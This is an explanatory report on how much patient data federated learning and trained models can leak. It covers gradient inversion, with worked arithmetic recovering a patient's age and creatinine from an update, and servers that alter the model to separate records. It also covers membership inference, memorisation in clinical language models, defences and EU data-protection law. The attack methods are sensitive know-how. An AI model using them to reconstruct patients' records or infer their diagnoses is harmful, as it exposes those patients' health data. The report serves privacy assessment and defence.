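A model might predict death in hospital from a patient's age and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and converts the total into a probability. Researchers call the weighted sum plus the bias a linear layer, and most neural networks contain at least one.

One patient is 71 and has a creatinine of 2.1. The model gives a 30% risk of death and the patient survives, so the error is 0.3. In this kind of model, the gradient for each weight is the error times the value that the weight multiplies, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. The update therefore holds three numbers:

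- for the age weight, 0.3 × 71 = 21.3
- for the creatinine weight, 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63
- for the bias, 0.3

The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 71 and 2.1, which is the patient's record. It can also tell the outcome from the sign of the third number. A predicted risk is always above 0 and below 1, so the error is positive for a patient who survived and negative for one who died.

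Sending changed weights instead of gradients doesn't help, because the server has the starting weights. If the hospital takes one step of size 0.01, the three numbers change by −0.213, −0.0063 and −0.003, and the ratios are still 71 and 2.1. Rescaling the patient's values before training doesn't help much either, because the server normally has the summary figures needed to undo it.

### A batch gives a weighted average

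Suppose the batch also includes a patient aged 50 with a creatinine of 1.0 and an error of 0.1. The gradients are now averages over the two patients: 13.15, 0.365 and 0.2. Division gives an age of 65.75 and a creatinine of 1.825, which describe nobody. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general rule, which in plain notation is

weight gradient / bias gradient = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ eᵢ

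where xᵢ is patient i's value, eᵢ is the error for that patient, and the sums run over the batch. The result is an average in which the patients with the largest errors count most. Here the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. They always add up to 1, but some can be negative. If the second error were −0.1, the division would give an age of 81.5, which is older than either patient.

The best reason to think that updates are safe is that they can compress many patients' records into far fewer numbers, as they do when a model calculates a single weighted sum of each patient's values. But a neural network's first layer may calculate a thousand different weighted sums of the same values. If each record has 30 values, a batch of 50 patients contains 1,500 unknown numbers, while the gradients of that first layer contain 31,000. So an update doesn't necessarily compress the records, although the server would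 still have to find a way to separate them from one another.

### Searching for records that fit the update

The most general method is to guess. The attacker looks for a record that would have produced the update the hospital sent:

x̂ = the x that minimises D(∇L(x, y), g)

Here g is the gradient the server received, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that a made-up record x with outcome y would produce in the same model, and D measures the distance between them. The attacker starts with random noise as x, calculates its gradient, and changes the noise slightly so that its gradient is closer to g. After thousands of repetitions, the noise may have become the patient's scan. The search fails if many different records produce almost the same gradient, or if small improvements in the match don't lead towards the true record.

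Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). The public code from Zhu's group attacked small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered much better images from deeper networks by comparing the directions of the gradients and favouring smooth images.

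Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, tested these attacks on medical images. Their attack became much stronger when it also used a template image and the averages that some networks store and send with their weights. Valadi and colleagues object that this relies heavily on knowing what such images look like, which doesn't transfer to ordinary photographs. The objection offers hospitals little reassurance, since chest X-rays look much alike and templates are easy to find. But the reliance on a template makes the results harder to interpret, because a convincing reconstruction may reflect the template more than the patient's X-ray.

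Researchers soon questioned the early demonstrations of these attacks. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became substantially weaker without them.

### The case that inversion is impractical

Valadi and colleagues make the most detailed case that the danger is smaller than it looks. In their study, since revised, the server is honest but curious and sees each hospital's update separately. Most of their other choices favour the attacker: one image per update, a single training step, and correct labels supplied in advance.

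A failed attack is hard to interpret, because the update may lack the information or the search may have failed to find it. A test that takes less computation addresses this problem by following a straight path from random noise to the true image. At points along the path, it checks whether a small step towards the true image improves the match to the update more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. The score is the share of comparisons that the random steps win. A score near 1 means that an attacker who starts from noise has nothing to guide the search towards the true image.

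The first tests used three object detectors, models that locate things in photographs. With normal training, the scores were 0.97 for YOLOv8-nano, 0.88 for RetinaNet and 0.91 for DETR. A step towards the true image made the match worse at 52%, 36% and 47% of the points respectively. Full attacks on all three produced only noise or faint colour.

Small design choices strongly affected how much the attack recovered. ResNet18, a common image classifier, has two versions with the same depth, width and capacity. One rescales its numbers before each filtering step, and the other rescales them after. With batches of 16 small images, the attack recovered recognisable content from the first version and nothing meaningful from the second.

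The rescaling explains part of this. During normal training, the layer uses the average and spread of the current batch, so the gradient depends on them as well, and they are computed from the image the attacker wants. When Valadi and colleagues had the layer use fixed, stored averages instead, both the previously resistant ResNet18 and YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable.

Rescaling layers can also leak information about patients. A hospital usually returns these layers' stored averages with its update, and each is a blend of 90% of the old value and 10% of the current batch's value. If the server sent out 0.50 and gets back 0.52, it can calculate that the batch's own average was 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70. Attacks that used these exact averages produced better reconstructions than earlier attacks. A hospital can withhold the averages, but attackers who estimated them from other images still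 got better results than with the earlier method.

On full-size photographs, only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, leaked anything recognisable. The attack recovered coarse shapes and colours from a batch of one image, but adding a second image reduced the result almost entirely to noise. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern, well-tuned systems. They report that other recent re-evaluations, including *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), also found attacks much more limited in realistic settings.

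Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software and so benefits if hospitals worry less. That is a reason to read the study carefully, not to dismiss it. The authors strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed, and they published their code. They are also frank about limits that matter to hospitals:

- They tested each setting on a single target image, and chose the full-size photograph because Swin-T leaked it, so another model might have leaked a different one.
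- Their cheap test stopped working on full-size photographs, where it gave every model a score of 0. The conclusion there rests on failed attacks alone.
- They excluded attackers who use knowledge learned from other images. One such attack, GradViT, reconstructs full-size images from a type of model that mostly resisted theirs, with help from the averages stored in a separate, already trained network. Wang, Gan and colleagues, in *GradInvDiff*, use an image generator to attack medical images.
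- They excluded servers that alter the model.
- They studied only images, although the Swedish hospital pilot that motivated them used tables.

The most important limit is that the paper's conclusions, by its own account, are not meant to cover many medical imaging projects. These projects use small networks, low resolution and the version of the design that rescales first, so they resemble the settings in which the attack succeeded.

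### Passive servers and tabular records

Hospitals' tables of blood tests and diagnoses usually go straight into a linear layer, so the server may be able to calculate a patient's record instead of guessing it. In many networks, each neuron in this layer passes on its weighted sum of the inputs only when the sum is positive, so a patient whose sum is negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the server can divide that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient to get the patient's exact record, however large the batch is.

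Earlier attacks recovered only the patients whose record alone activated some neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses those records to recover more. The server calculates what a recovered record contributed to every other neuron's gradient and subtracts it. Some gradients that mixed two patients' records then contain only one, so the server can recover that record too. It repeats this until no remaining gradient contains a single patient's record. The server can also tell a real record from a mixture without the originals by checking it against the update.

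They tested this on networks with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and a server that alters nothing. Each hospital took one training step. The share of the batch that the server recovered exactly was as follows:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Table of smartphone motion measurements | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
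| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These figures show that the type of model can matter more than batch size. They don't contradict Valadi and colleagues, whose image models don't begin with a linear layer of this kind. The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the experiments used random starting weights, so the results apply most directly to the first round. A hospital table with few columns may also be harder to attack, because fewer of its patients have values extreme enough to be the only one activating a neuron.

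The attack tends to recover the most unusual records first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 and then stalled, and most of those were unusual, such as very dark pictures. The equivalent in a hospital would probably be a patient with very abnormal results or a rare combination of diagnoses. Such a patient is also easier to identify from the record, so an average recovery rate of 11% may understate the harm.

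*SPEAR++* (2025) uses another method to recover training data exactly, also with a server that only reads the updates it receives. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it reconstructed all 100 test batches of 150 small photographs, but only 7% of batches of 210. The batch must be no larger than the number of values in each record, a condition that is easily met with images but rarely with tables.

Some hospitals train decision trees instead of neural networks on their tabular data. This avoids sending gradients, but *TimberStrike* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack on federated trees too.

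### When the server alters the model

Even when no patient stands out, a malicious server can send the hospital a model whose weights make different patients activate different neurons. The hospital trains it as usual and returns an update that is much easier to separate into individual patients' contributions.

Diana and colleagues used an altered model to recover records from a US census survey of incomes. The model in effect lines up the records and cuts the line into slices, and the server compares the totals on either side of each cut. If a slice contains one record, the difference between the totals reveals that record. If it contains several, the server cuts more finely in the next round. The server recovered all 2,048 records held by a single participant within 11 rounds, with each update being one gradient over all of them.

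The server could also prove that its reconstructions were right. This matters more for tables than for images, because a garbled X-ray is obvious but an invented row of blood results looks just like a real one. An older attack on the same data produced nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones after four rounds, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

Hospitals are easy targets for an attack that takes several rounds, because they typically train on the same patients each round. But a single round can be enough. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi let the server alter the model and gave the server one batch of similar data, it recovered whole batches of 512 rows from a table of motion measurements.

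Image models usually have filtering layers before the first linear layer, so division returns intermediate values, not the picture itself. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the image from those values, using the fact that most real images can be compressed a great deal. Their server changes the model's weights but not its agreed design. The test data included photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of lung and colon tissue. Across all their tests, the reconstructions had a PSNR, a measure in decibels of how closely an image matches the original, up to seven times as high as those from earlier attacks.

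A server can also weaken privacy without secretly changing anything, because it usually designs the model. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank fine-tuning, in which a hospital trains only a small add-on to an existing model. This makes the update much smaller, which should make it less revealing, but their server specified some extra trainable weights that reflect where each patch of the image belongs. On small photographs, with one image per update, these weights raised the PSNR of the reconstructed images by about 10 decibels, cutting the average squared error to roughly a tenth.

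Badiya and colleagues still classify this server as honest but curious because it announces the design openly and then follows the protocol, so a hospital that looked only for tampering would find nothing wrong. They also argue that the extra weights improve the model, which would give a hospital a good reason to accept them.

### Can a hospital notice an altered model?

Hospitals have one advantage over a malicious server because they receive the altered model before they send anything back. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that an attack can't be both highly effective and well hidden, especially when hospitals take several local training steps and use common rescaling layers. They think basic monitoring would often catch such an attack. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about newer, supposedly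 stealthy attacks. It proposes that participants look for statistically improbable patterns in the weights and for odd behaviour of the error and gradients during training.

These checks need few resources and require no change to the protocol, so hospitals should probably use them. But they only help a hospital that runs them, and Diana and colleagues assume that participants train whatever model they receive. Their attack and the one by Gong and colleagues are also newer than both detection studies. Diana and colleagues say that theirs is harder to detect than its predecessor because the model can keep changing from round to round as it would in normal training, so checks designed for older attacks may not catch it.

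### Clinical notes and reports

Text seems harder to reconstruct than images because the attacker has to find the exact words rather than an approximation. But the number of possible words is limited. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and the gradients narrow down which lists the hospital could have used.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a server that only observes. In tests on Wikipedia text with current language models that read a whole passage at once, the attack recovered text with a word-overlap score of 60% from batches of up to 16 passages. With models that read from left to right, the score stayed above 70% even when the participant added a small amount of random noise to the gradients, a defense that had defeated the best earlier attack. The tests did not use medical records, but a discharge letter recovered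 with a score of 60% could easily include the diagnosis.

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) compares how well an attacker can recover the words of reports when models split text in different ways. An attacker may recover a medical term whole if the model stores it as a single unit, but has to reassemble it if the model breaks it into fragments.

### Defences tested on medical images

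Most defences blur or withhold part of the update, for instance by adding noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, try to add noise only where it is needed. Each hospital runs an image generator that imitates an attacker by trying to reconstruct the training images. The hospital then adds noise to the parts of each image that the generator reveals, using less on the areas that matter for diagnosis, and trains on the altered images.

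On chest X-rays, this lowered the PSNR of the attacker's reconstructions by 3.73 decibels compared with no defence, which made the average squared error about 2.4 times as large. On photographs of the retina, it lowered the PSNR by 2.78 decibels, which made the error about 1.9 times as large. The model's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was less than 1% lower than with the best existing defences.

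This defence is useful extra protection, but it is not a guarantee. A reconstruction with twice the error may still show a tumour or a pacemaker. The defence also depends on how closely the simulated attacker resembles the real one, and a better attacker might succeed despite noise designed to stop a weaker one.

Jiang and colleagues also explain why medical images can be more exposed than photographs. Images in one medical dataset vary little, so the stored averages in the rescaling layers describe each image quite well. Those averages become more accurate as training goes on, which helps attackers who use them. Starting from a pre-trained model, as many projects do, makes early updates more revealing. However, a diagnosis usually has only a few possible labels, so many images in a batch share one, which makes the attack harder.

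A more radical option is to change what the hospital sends. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each participant share only a second network that generates most of the model's weights. The model's final layer and the second network's private input stay at the hospital. They report strong protection at competitive accuracy, but their results don't show how the method would perform on scans.

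### Which hospitals are most exposed

A hospital is most exposed if it trains on tables with a network that begins with a linear layer, uses small batches and takes a single training step before sending its update. A server that only reads the updates, without tampering with the training, may then recover most of a batch exactly. The intensive-care federation that Tertulino and colleagues simulated was much safer against such a server, because it used batches of 512 and a hospital with 3,000 training records took 18 steps per round. An update from several steps mixes the batches together, and the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi can't yet separate them. However, *SPEAR++* recovered images from some updates that combined several steps, so taking more steps doesn't guarantee safety.

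Small hospitals have the most to gain from joining and are also the easiest to attack. If a hospital has only 40 patients with a rare disease, they all fit into one batch, so one local epoch is a single step. Its patients are also more likely to be recognisable. Training for more local epochs would make the hospital's updates harder to invert, but would let its model drift further from the other hospitals' models.

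The evidence suggests that reconstruction is unlikely when a large network is trained on scans in the usual way and the server doesn't tamper. This evidence is weaker for small networks and for attackers who have an image generator trained on similar scans. No hospital can rely on large batches for protection against a malicious server, as the 2,048 census records show.

Hospitals can't count on large batches and many training steps to protect privacy if the server chooses these settings, because the server could ask for batches of one patient without breaking the protocol. A hospital that relies on these settings should fix them in its own software and refuse any training job that changes them.

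## What the finished model can reveal

The argument that a hospital can join without trusting the server holds only if the finished model reveals nothing about any individual patient. Keeping the model from the server doesn't prevent such leaks, because the members and later users still have the model.

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that stay inside a health system from models that developers release through a website, a programming interface or a download. The operator of a website can log and limit queries. Once someone has the model's weights, as every member hospital does, nobody can log or limit their queries or take the model back.

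### How an attacker recognises a training record

Membership inference tests whether a given person's record was used in training. It works because a model tends to make more confident predictions on records it was trained on than on new ones.

Suppose a model predicts the right outcome for 95% of its training patients and 85% of new patients. A crude attacker guesses that someone was in the training data whenever the model predicts their outcome correctly. This catches 95% of the training patients but also wrongly flags 85% of other patients. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 10 percentage points, which equals the gap in the model's accuracy between training patients and new ones. Yeom and colleagues formalised this link between overfitting and leakage in 2018, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

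Better attacks set a baseline for each patient. Take a model that predicts death in hospital, and two patients who survived:

- The first had a minor infection, and the model gives her a 99% chance of survival. Similar models trained without her record also give about 99%, so the high confidence is no evidence that she was in the training data.
- The second had organ failure, and the model gives him a 90% chance. Similar models trained without his record give about 40%. The gap suggests that this model's training data included him.

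Shokri and colleagues introduced the standard way to get such comparisons in 2017. The attacker trains several imitation models, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. The attacker then uses the models' confidence on records inside and outside their own training data to train a classifier to tell the two apart. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that the original version substantially underestimated leakage. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the baseline idea to image generators by correcting for how hard each medical image is to reproduce.

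### Why membership can reveal a diagnosis

An attacker needs at least part of a patient's record to find out whether the patient was in the training data, but the attack can still reveal a diagnosis missing from that part. For example, an insurer might hold an applicant's routine blood results and want to know whether he has HIV. If a hospital network trained its model only on HIV patients, the insurer would learn that he has HIV by finding out that he was in the training data.

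*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes a small community whose hospital trains a model on diabetic patients to predict who will be readmitted. An attacker who knows only part of Alice's record works out that she was in the training data and therefore very likely has diabetes.

How much membership reveals depends on who else is in the data. If a tenth of the training patients have HIV, membership alone suggests a 10% chance that the applicant has it. If the hospital trained on all its adult patients, membership reveals only that he went there. Someone in a disease cohort may only have been evaluated for the disease, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, but an insurer might not care about the distinction.

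### Genetic studies had the same problem

Geneticists encountered membership inference before machine-learning researchers did. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a person's DNA is part of a mixture from many people. They were interested in forensics, but the method also works on the averages that genetic studies publish.

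The method uses places in the genome where people carry one of two variants, A or B. Everyone has two copies, so a person's own frequency of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. For each marker, the attacker calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's frequency, P is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is the frequency in the study. D is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the population.

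Suppose P is 0.30, the person has two copies of A, and the study has 100 participants. If she took part, her own DNA shifts the expected frequency in the study to 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, so D is 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007. One marker proves nothing, because the frequency in a group of 100 people typically differs from the population's by about 0.03 by chance. But chance differences go both ways and mostly cancel out over many markers, while a participant's DNA always shifts the study's frequencies slightly towards her own. Over 50,000 independent markers with the same P, the chance variation in the average falls to about 0.00014, while the average shift from her DNA stays at about 0.003.

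Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA mixtures they had made. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each person supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the test also picked out contributors' parents, so an attacker may be able to use a relative's DNA instead of the target's.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published such averages openly until 2008, when it moved them behind access controls as a temporary measure that lasted ten years. Those at the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* (2016) heard that, as a result, researchers who wanted only the averages generally had to apply for the individual records as well. Participants also noted that an attacker must already have the target's genetic data, which reveals a good deal about health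 by itself.

NIH reopened access to most of the genomic averages in 2018. Green (2018) wrote in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that NIH knew of no case, outside research demonstrations, in which anyone had used them to match a person to a study. Extra protection remained available for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) still listed genomic averages among the data that typically should not need access controls.

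NIH is stricter about generative AI models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) told researchers who train such models on NIH's access-controlled genomic data not to share them with anyone who lacks approval for the same data, and not to keep them after the project ends. NIH calls this a temporary pause too. The stricter rule seems reasonable, since a generative model may reproduce pieces of individual records, which an average can't do.

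### Memorisation and ordinary medical inference

Memorisation means that a model reproduces content from its training data, such as a sentence from a discharge letter. An attacker who exploits it doesn't need a candidate record to check and may learn something new. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that language models sometimes generate near-verbatim text that was never in their training data, so a match between an output and a real record isn't always memorisation. A tester has to compare the outputs with the training records and allow for coincidence.

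A model's ordinary predictions can also reveal a diagnosis. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A good model should suggest tuberculosis, whether or not this patient's record was in the training data. That is an inference about a group, like the insurer's conclusion about smokers. But if the model suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because a patient like that in the training data had it, the model has leaked that patient's diagnosis.

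### Membership tests on medical models

Recent attacks on medical language models have mostly done little better than guessing. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records. They tested whether the attack could distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in Llemr's training data from 10,000 that its developers had held back. The attack's AUC was 0.54, against 0.5 for guessing.

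An attack set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members correctly flagged 1.46% of members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that is 146 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 98.5% of the flags would be wrong. Rewording the questions made no real difference (1.59% of members were flagged), so an attacker wouldn't need the exact training text.

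Tonekaboni and colleagues attacked EHRMamba2, a model trained on sequences of diagnosis, medication and test codes from a public hospital database. They compared scores for 10,000 samples from the training and test patients and found no statistically significant difference, even though the attacker had long stretches of each record.

They also tried to get the model to reveal sensitive diagnoses after removing directly related codes from the prompt. Given only demographic information, it flagged nobody. Given each patient's first 50 codes, it flagged 202 people for mental health conditions. It was correct for 72% of them, but found only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. Some of this is surely ordinary medical inference. Their example of a suspicious result is a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its runs. Falls are a fairly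 well-known sign of heavy drinking, so this is weak evidence that the model memorised anyone's record.

These results offer hospital networks only limited reassurance. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that membership attacks have reached an AUC of about 0.9 on small fine-tuned language models, but only about 0.5 on large models trained on diverse text. Many hospital models are trained on small or uniform datasets, which makes them overfit more. Federated learning may help, since a model trained on patients from 20 hospitals should overfit less than one trained on patients from a single hospital.

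None of these medical tests used federated training, but the results probably carry over because federated training produces the same kind of model. A member hospital might learn more than an outsider, since it receives a new version of the model every round and can track how the model's confidence on a particular record changes.

### Models that reproduce clinical notes

The evidence of memorisation is much stronger. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale that still contained identifying details. They then gave the model the beginning of each record and let it continue. Its 10,000 responses reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

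This attacker already has part of the record, and the attack works much better when that part is longer. When the attacker had the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), 2.3% of the model's responses contained a run of 30 tokens copied from the record. With 500 tokens, 28% did. But the same model produced such a run 7% of the time before it was trained on any of the records, presumably because so much clinical text is standard phrasing.

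Stopping training early would not have prevented this. In a second model tracked during training, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who have no part of the patient's notes. They trained an openly available language model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices, then asked it to write a note about a particular patient. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 similar patients who weren't in it. About half of each group had the diagnosis. The AUC for telling training patients with the diagnosis from those without it was as follows:

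| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The details in the last row appear on an appointment reminder. A spouse, a billing clerk, or another hospital in the network that treated the same person could easily have them. In the comparison group of similar patients outside the training data, the same details gave an AUC of only about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV, which shows that the result was mostly due to memorisation.

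When the model's note attributed HIV to a training patient from the appointment details, it was right every time. However, nearly half of the patients in the test had HIV, compared with 1% in the training data. Suppose the model reveals half of the true cases and wrongly attributes HIV to 1% of the other patients. A test with about 100 patients without HIV could easily miss that error rate. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them with HIV, the model would correctly attribute HIV to 50 and wrongly attribute it to 99.

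These figures may be atypical for other reasons too. The AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues used notes with names left in, chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and didn't give the model the further training that chatbots get. They also found that 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Even so, the experiment refutes the claim that a finished model reveals nothing about any individual patient.

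### Patients with rare conditions

An attack's average success can hide the total exposure of a few patients. An attack that identifies 50 of 10,000 training patients with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.5 = 0.5025, which looks like complete failure because random guessing scores 0.5.

Researchers therefore prefer to report how many members an attack finds while wrongly identifying very few non-members as members, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. This measure has limits too, because the 1.46% for Llemr could mean either that every record is slightly exposed or that about 46 of the 10,000 are completely exposed and the rest are safe. Testing at a much lower false-positive rate, such as 0.01%, would help distinguish these cases.

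The few patients who are exposed are likely to be unusual. If a model is trained on hundreds of people with pneumonia, adding one more barely changes its predictions. But adding the only patient with a rare metabolic disease may greatly change its predictions for that disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found this pattern in ordinary photographs, where the most vulnerable images were unclear or atypical, such as a cat hidden behind a red net.

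There is little direct evidence on rare patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted EHRMamba2 with a patient's age and a code that appears only once in the training data. They were concerned by two results, one involving sedative dependence and the other a mild manic episode. Both codes almost state the sensitive diagnosis the test was looking for, so the model may not have memorised anyone. It also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the data, which makes it less likely to reveal a rare diagnosis unprompted. But they didn't measure how often an attack succeeds against rare patients, which a hospital would most need to know.

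Before agreeing to release a model, a hospital can test what these attacks reveal. It can keep some patients out of training, run the attacks on them and on patients whose records were used, and look separately at patients with rare diagnoses. A successful attack is a reason to refuse. Even if every attack fails, a better one may still succeed, and only noise added during training can put a limit on what any attacker could learn.

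## When a model or an update counts as personal data in law

A hospital can use attack tests to measure how much an update or a model leaks, but not to determine how much leakage the law allows. In the EU, that depends on whether the update or model is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly everything an organisation does with personal data and does not apply to anonymous information.

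If updates are personal data, a hospital discloses patient information every time it sends one. It needs a legal basis for these disclosures and an agreement on what the server's operator may do with the updates. If the server is outside the European Economic Area, the hospital also has to meet the GDPR's rules on international transfers. If intruders steal stored updates, the organisation responsible normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours. If the finished model is personal data, everyone who keeps a copy also has legal duties.

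If updates and models are anonymous, the hospital avoids all of this, but it still needs a legal basis for the training, because the training uses identifiable records.

### Health data need two justifications

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Article 9 also forbids the use of health data, a "special category", unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of health care and, under certain conditions, scientific research.

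A hospital therefore needs both a legal basis and an exception that allows it to process health data. Several of these, including the public-interest basis and the health-care exception, generally depend on further rules in national law, so the same federated project can be lawful in one EU country and legally doubtful in another.

### When a patient is identifiable

Removing names doesn't make data anonymous. The GDPR's preamble requires an organisation to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", by itself or by anyone else, to identify the person the data describes. The cost of identifying someone, the time it takes and the available technology all count.

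Identifying a patient from an update normally means recovering a record from it and then working out whose record it is. A server can recover the record of the 71-year-old with a creatinine of 2.1 by dividing gradients, but many other people share those two values. A record with 30 blood results probably fits only one patient, although an attacker would still need another source that links those results to a name. Clinical notes may contain the name, in which case the attacker needs no other source.

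### The EU regulators' test for AI models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model is not necessarily anonymous just because it wasn't designed to reveal its training data. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

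Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant":

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, even if the result is only probable
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the training data. A hospital that reports only an attack's average success hasn't shown that its model is anonymous, because the average can be low even when a few patients are completely exposed.

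The hospital also has to consider attackers who were never meant to have access, and attackers who have the model's weights. Under the opinion, the setting in which a model is released matters, so a network can more easily argue that a model is anonymous if it stays inside the hospitals than if anyone can download it. Either way, the network has to document its reasoning, because a regulator without enough evidence has no reason to accept that the model is anonymous.

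The opinion is mainly about finished models, but its definition of a model includes models that will be trained further. A hospital's changed weights fit that definition well, since they are a model the hospital has just trained on its own patients' records. Gradients fit it less well, but it would be odd to treat them differently, because a server that knows the starting weights can often convert between the two.

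Anonymity also affects what happens if one hospital in the network trained on its records unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, an organisation should check that its development was lawful before using it, in proportion to the risk. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use. A hospital that joins a network with 20 members it can't inspect therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to want strong privacy protection in the finished model.

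The June 2025 briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency applies the same approach to federated learning. According to the briefing, hospitals should determine before a project starts whether anyone can extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange. The organisation responsible for the data has to determine this for its own system, and patients should be told if there is a risk.

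These assessments can go out of date, because the legal test takes technological developments into account and several of the strongest attacks on updates appeared after the briefing. A hospital that concluded in early 2025 that nobody could separate the patients in a batch of 64 would have to reconsider after Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovered whole batches of that size from a table.

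### Data that identify a patient to one party but not another

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has ruled on whose ability to identify a person matters in deciding whether data is personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't link a comment to its author without further information. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

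According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation really prevents that recipient from identifying the people concerned, even though they still are for the sender.

The SRB did not win outright, because the court set aside the earlier judgment in its favour and sent the case back to the lower court. The court held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

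The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the findings apply equally to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way.

Cuatrecasas' *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials* describes an older case in which a visitor's changing internet address was personal data for a website operator that had the means to identify the visitor. In another older case, a vehicle identification number was not personal data for the manufacturer but became personal data once an independent operator could link it to an owner.

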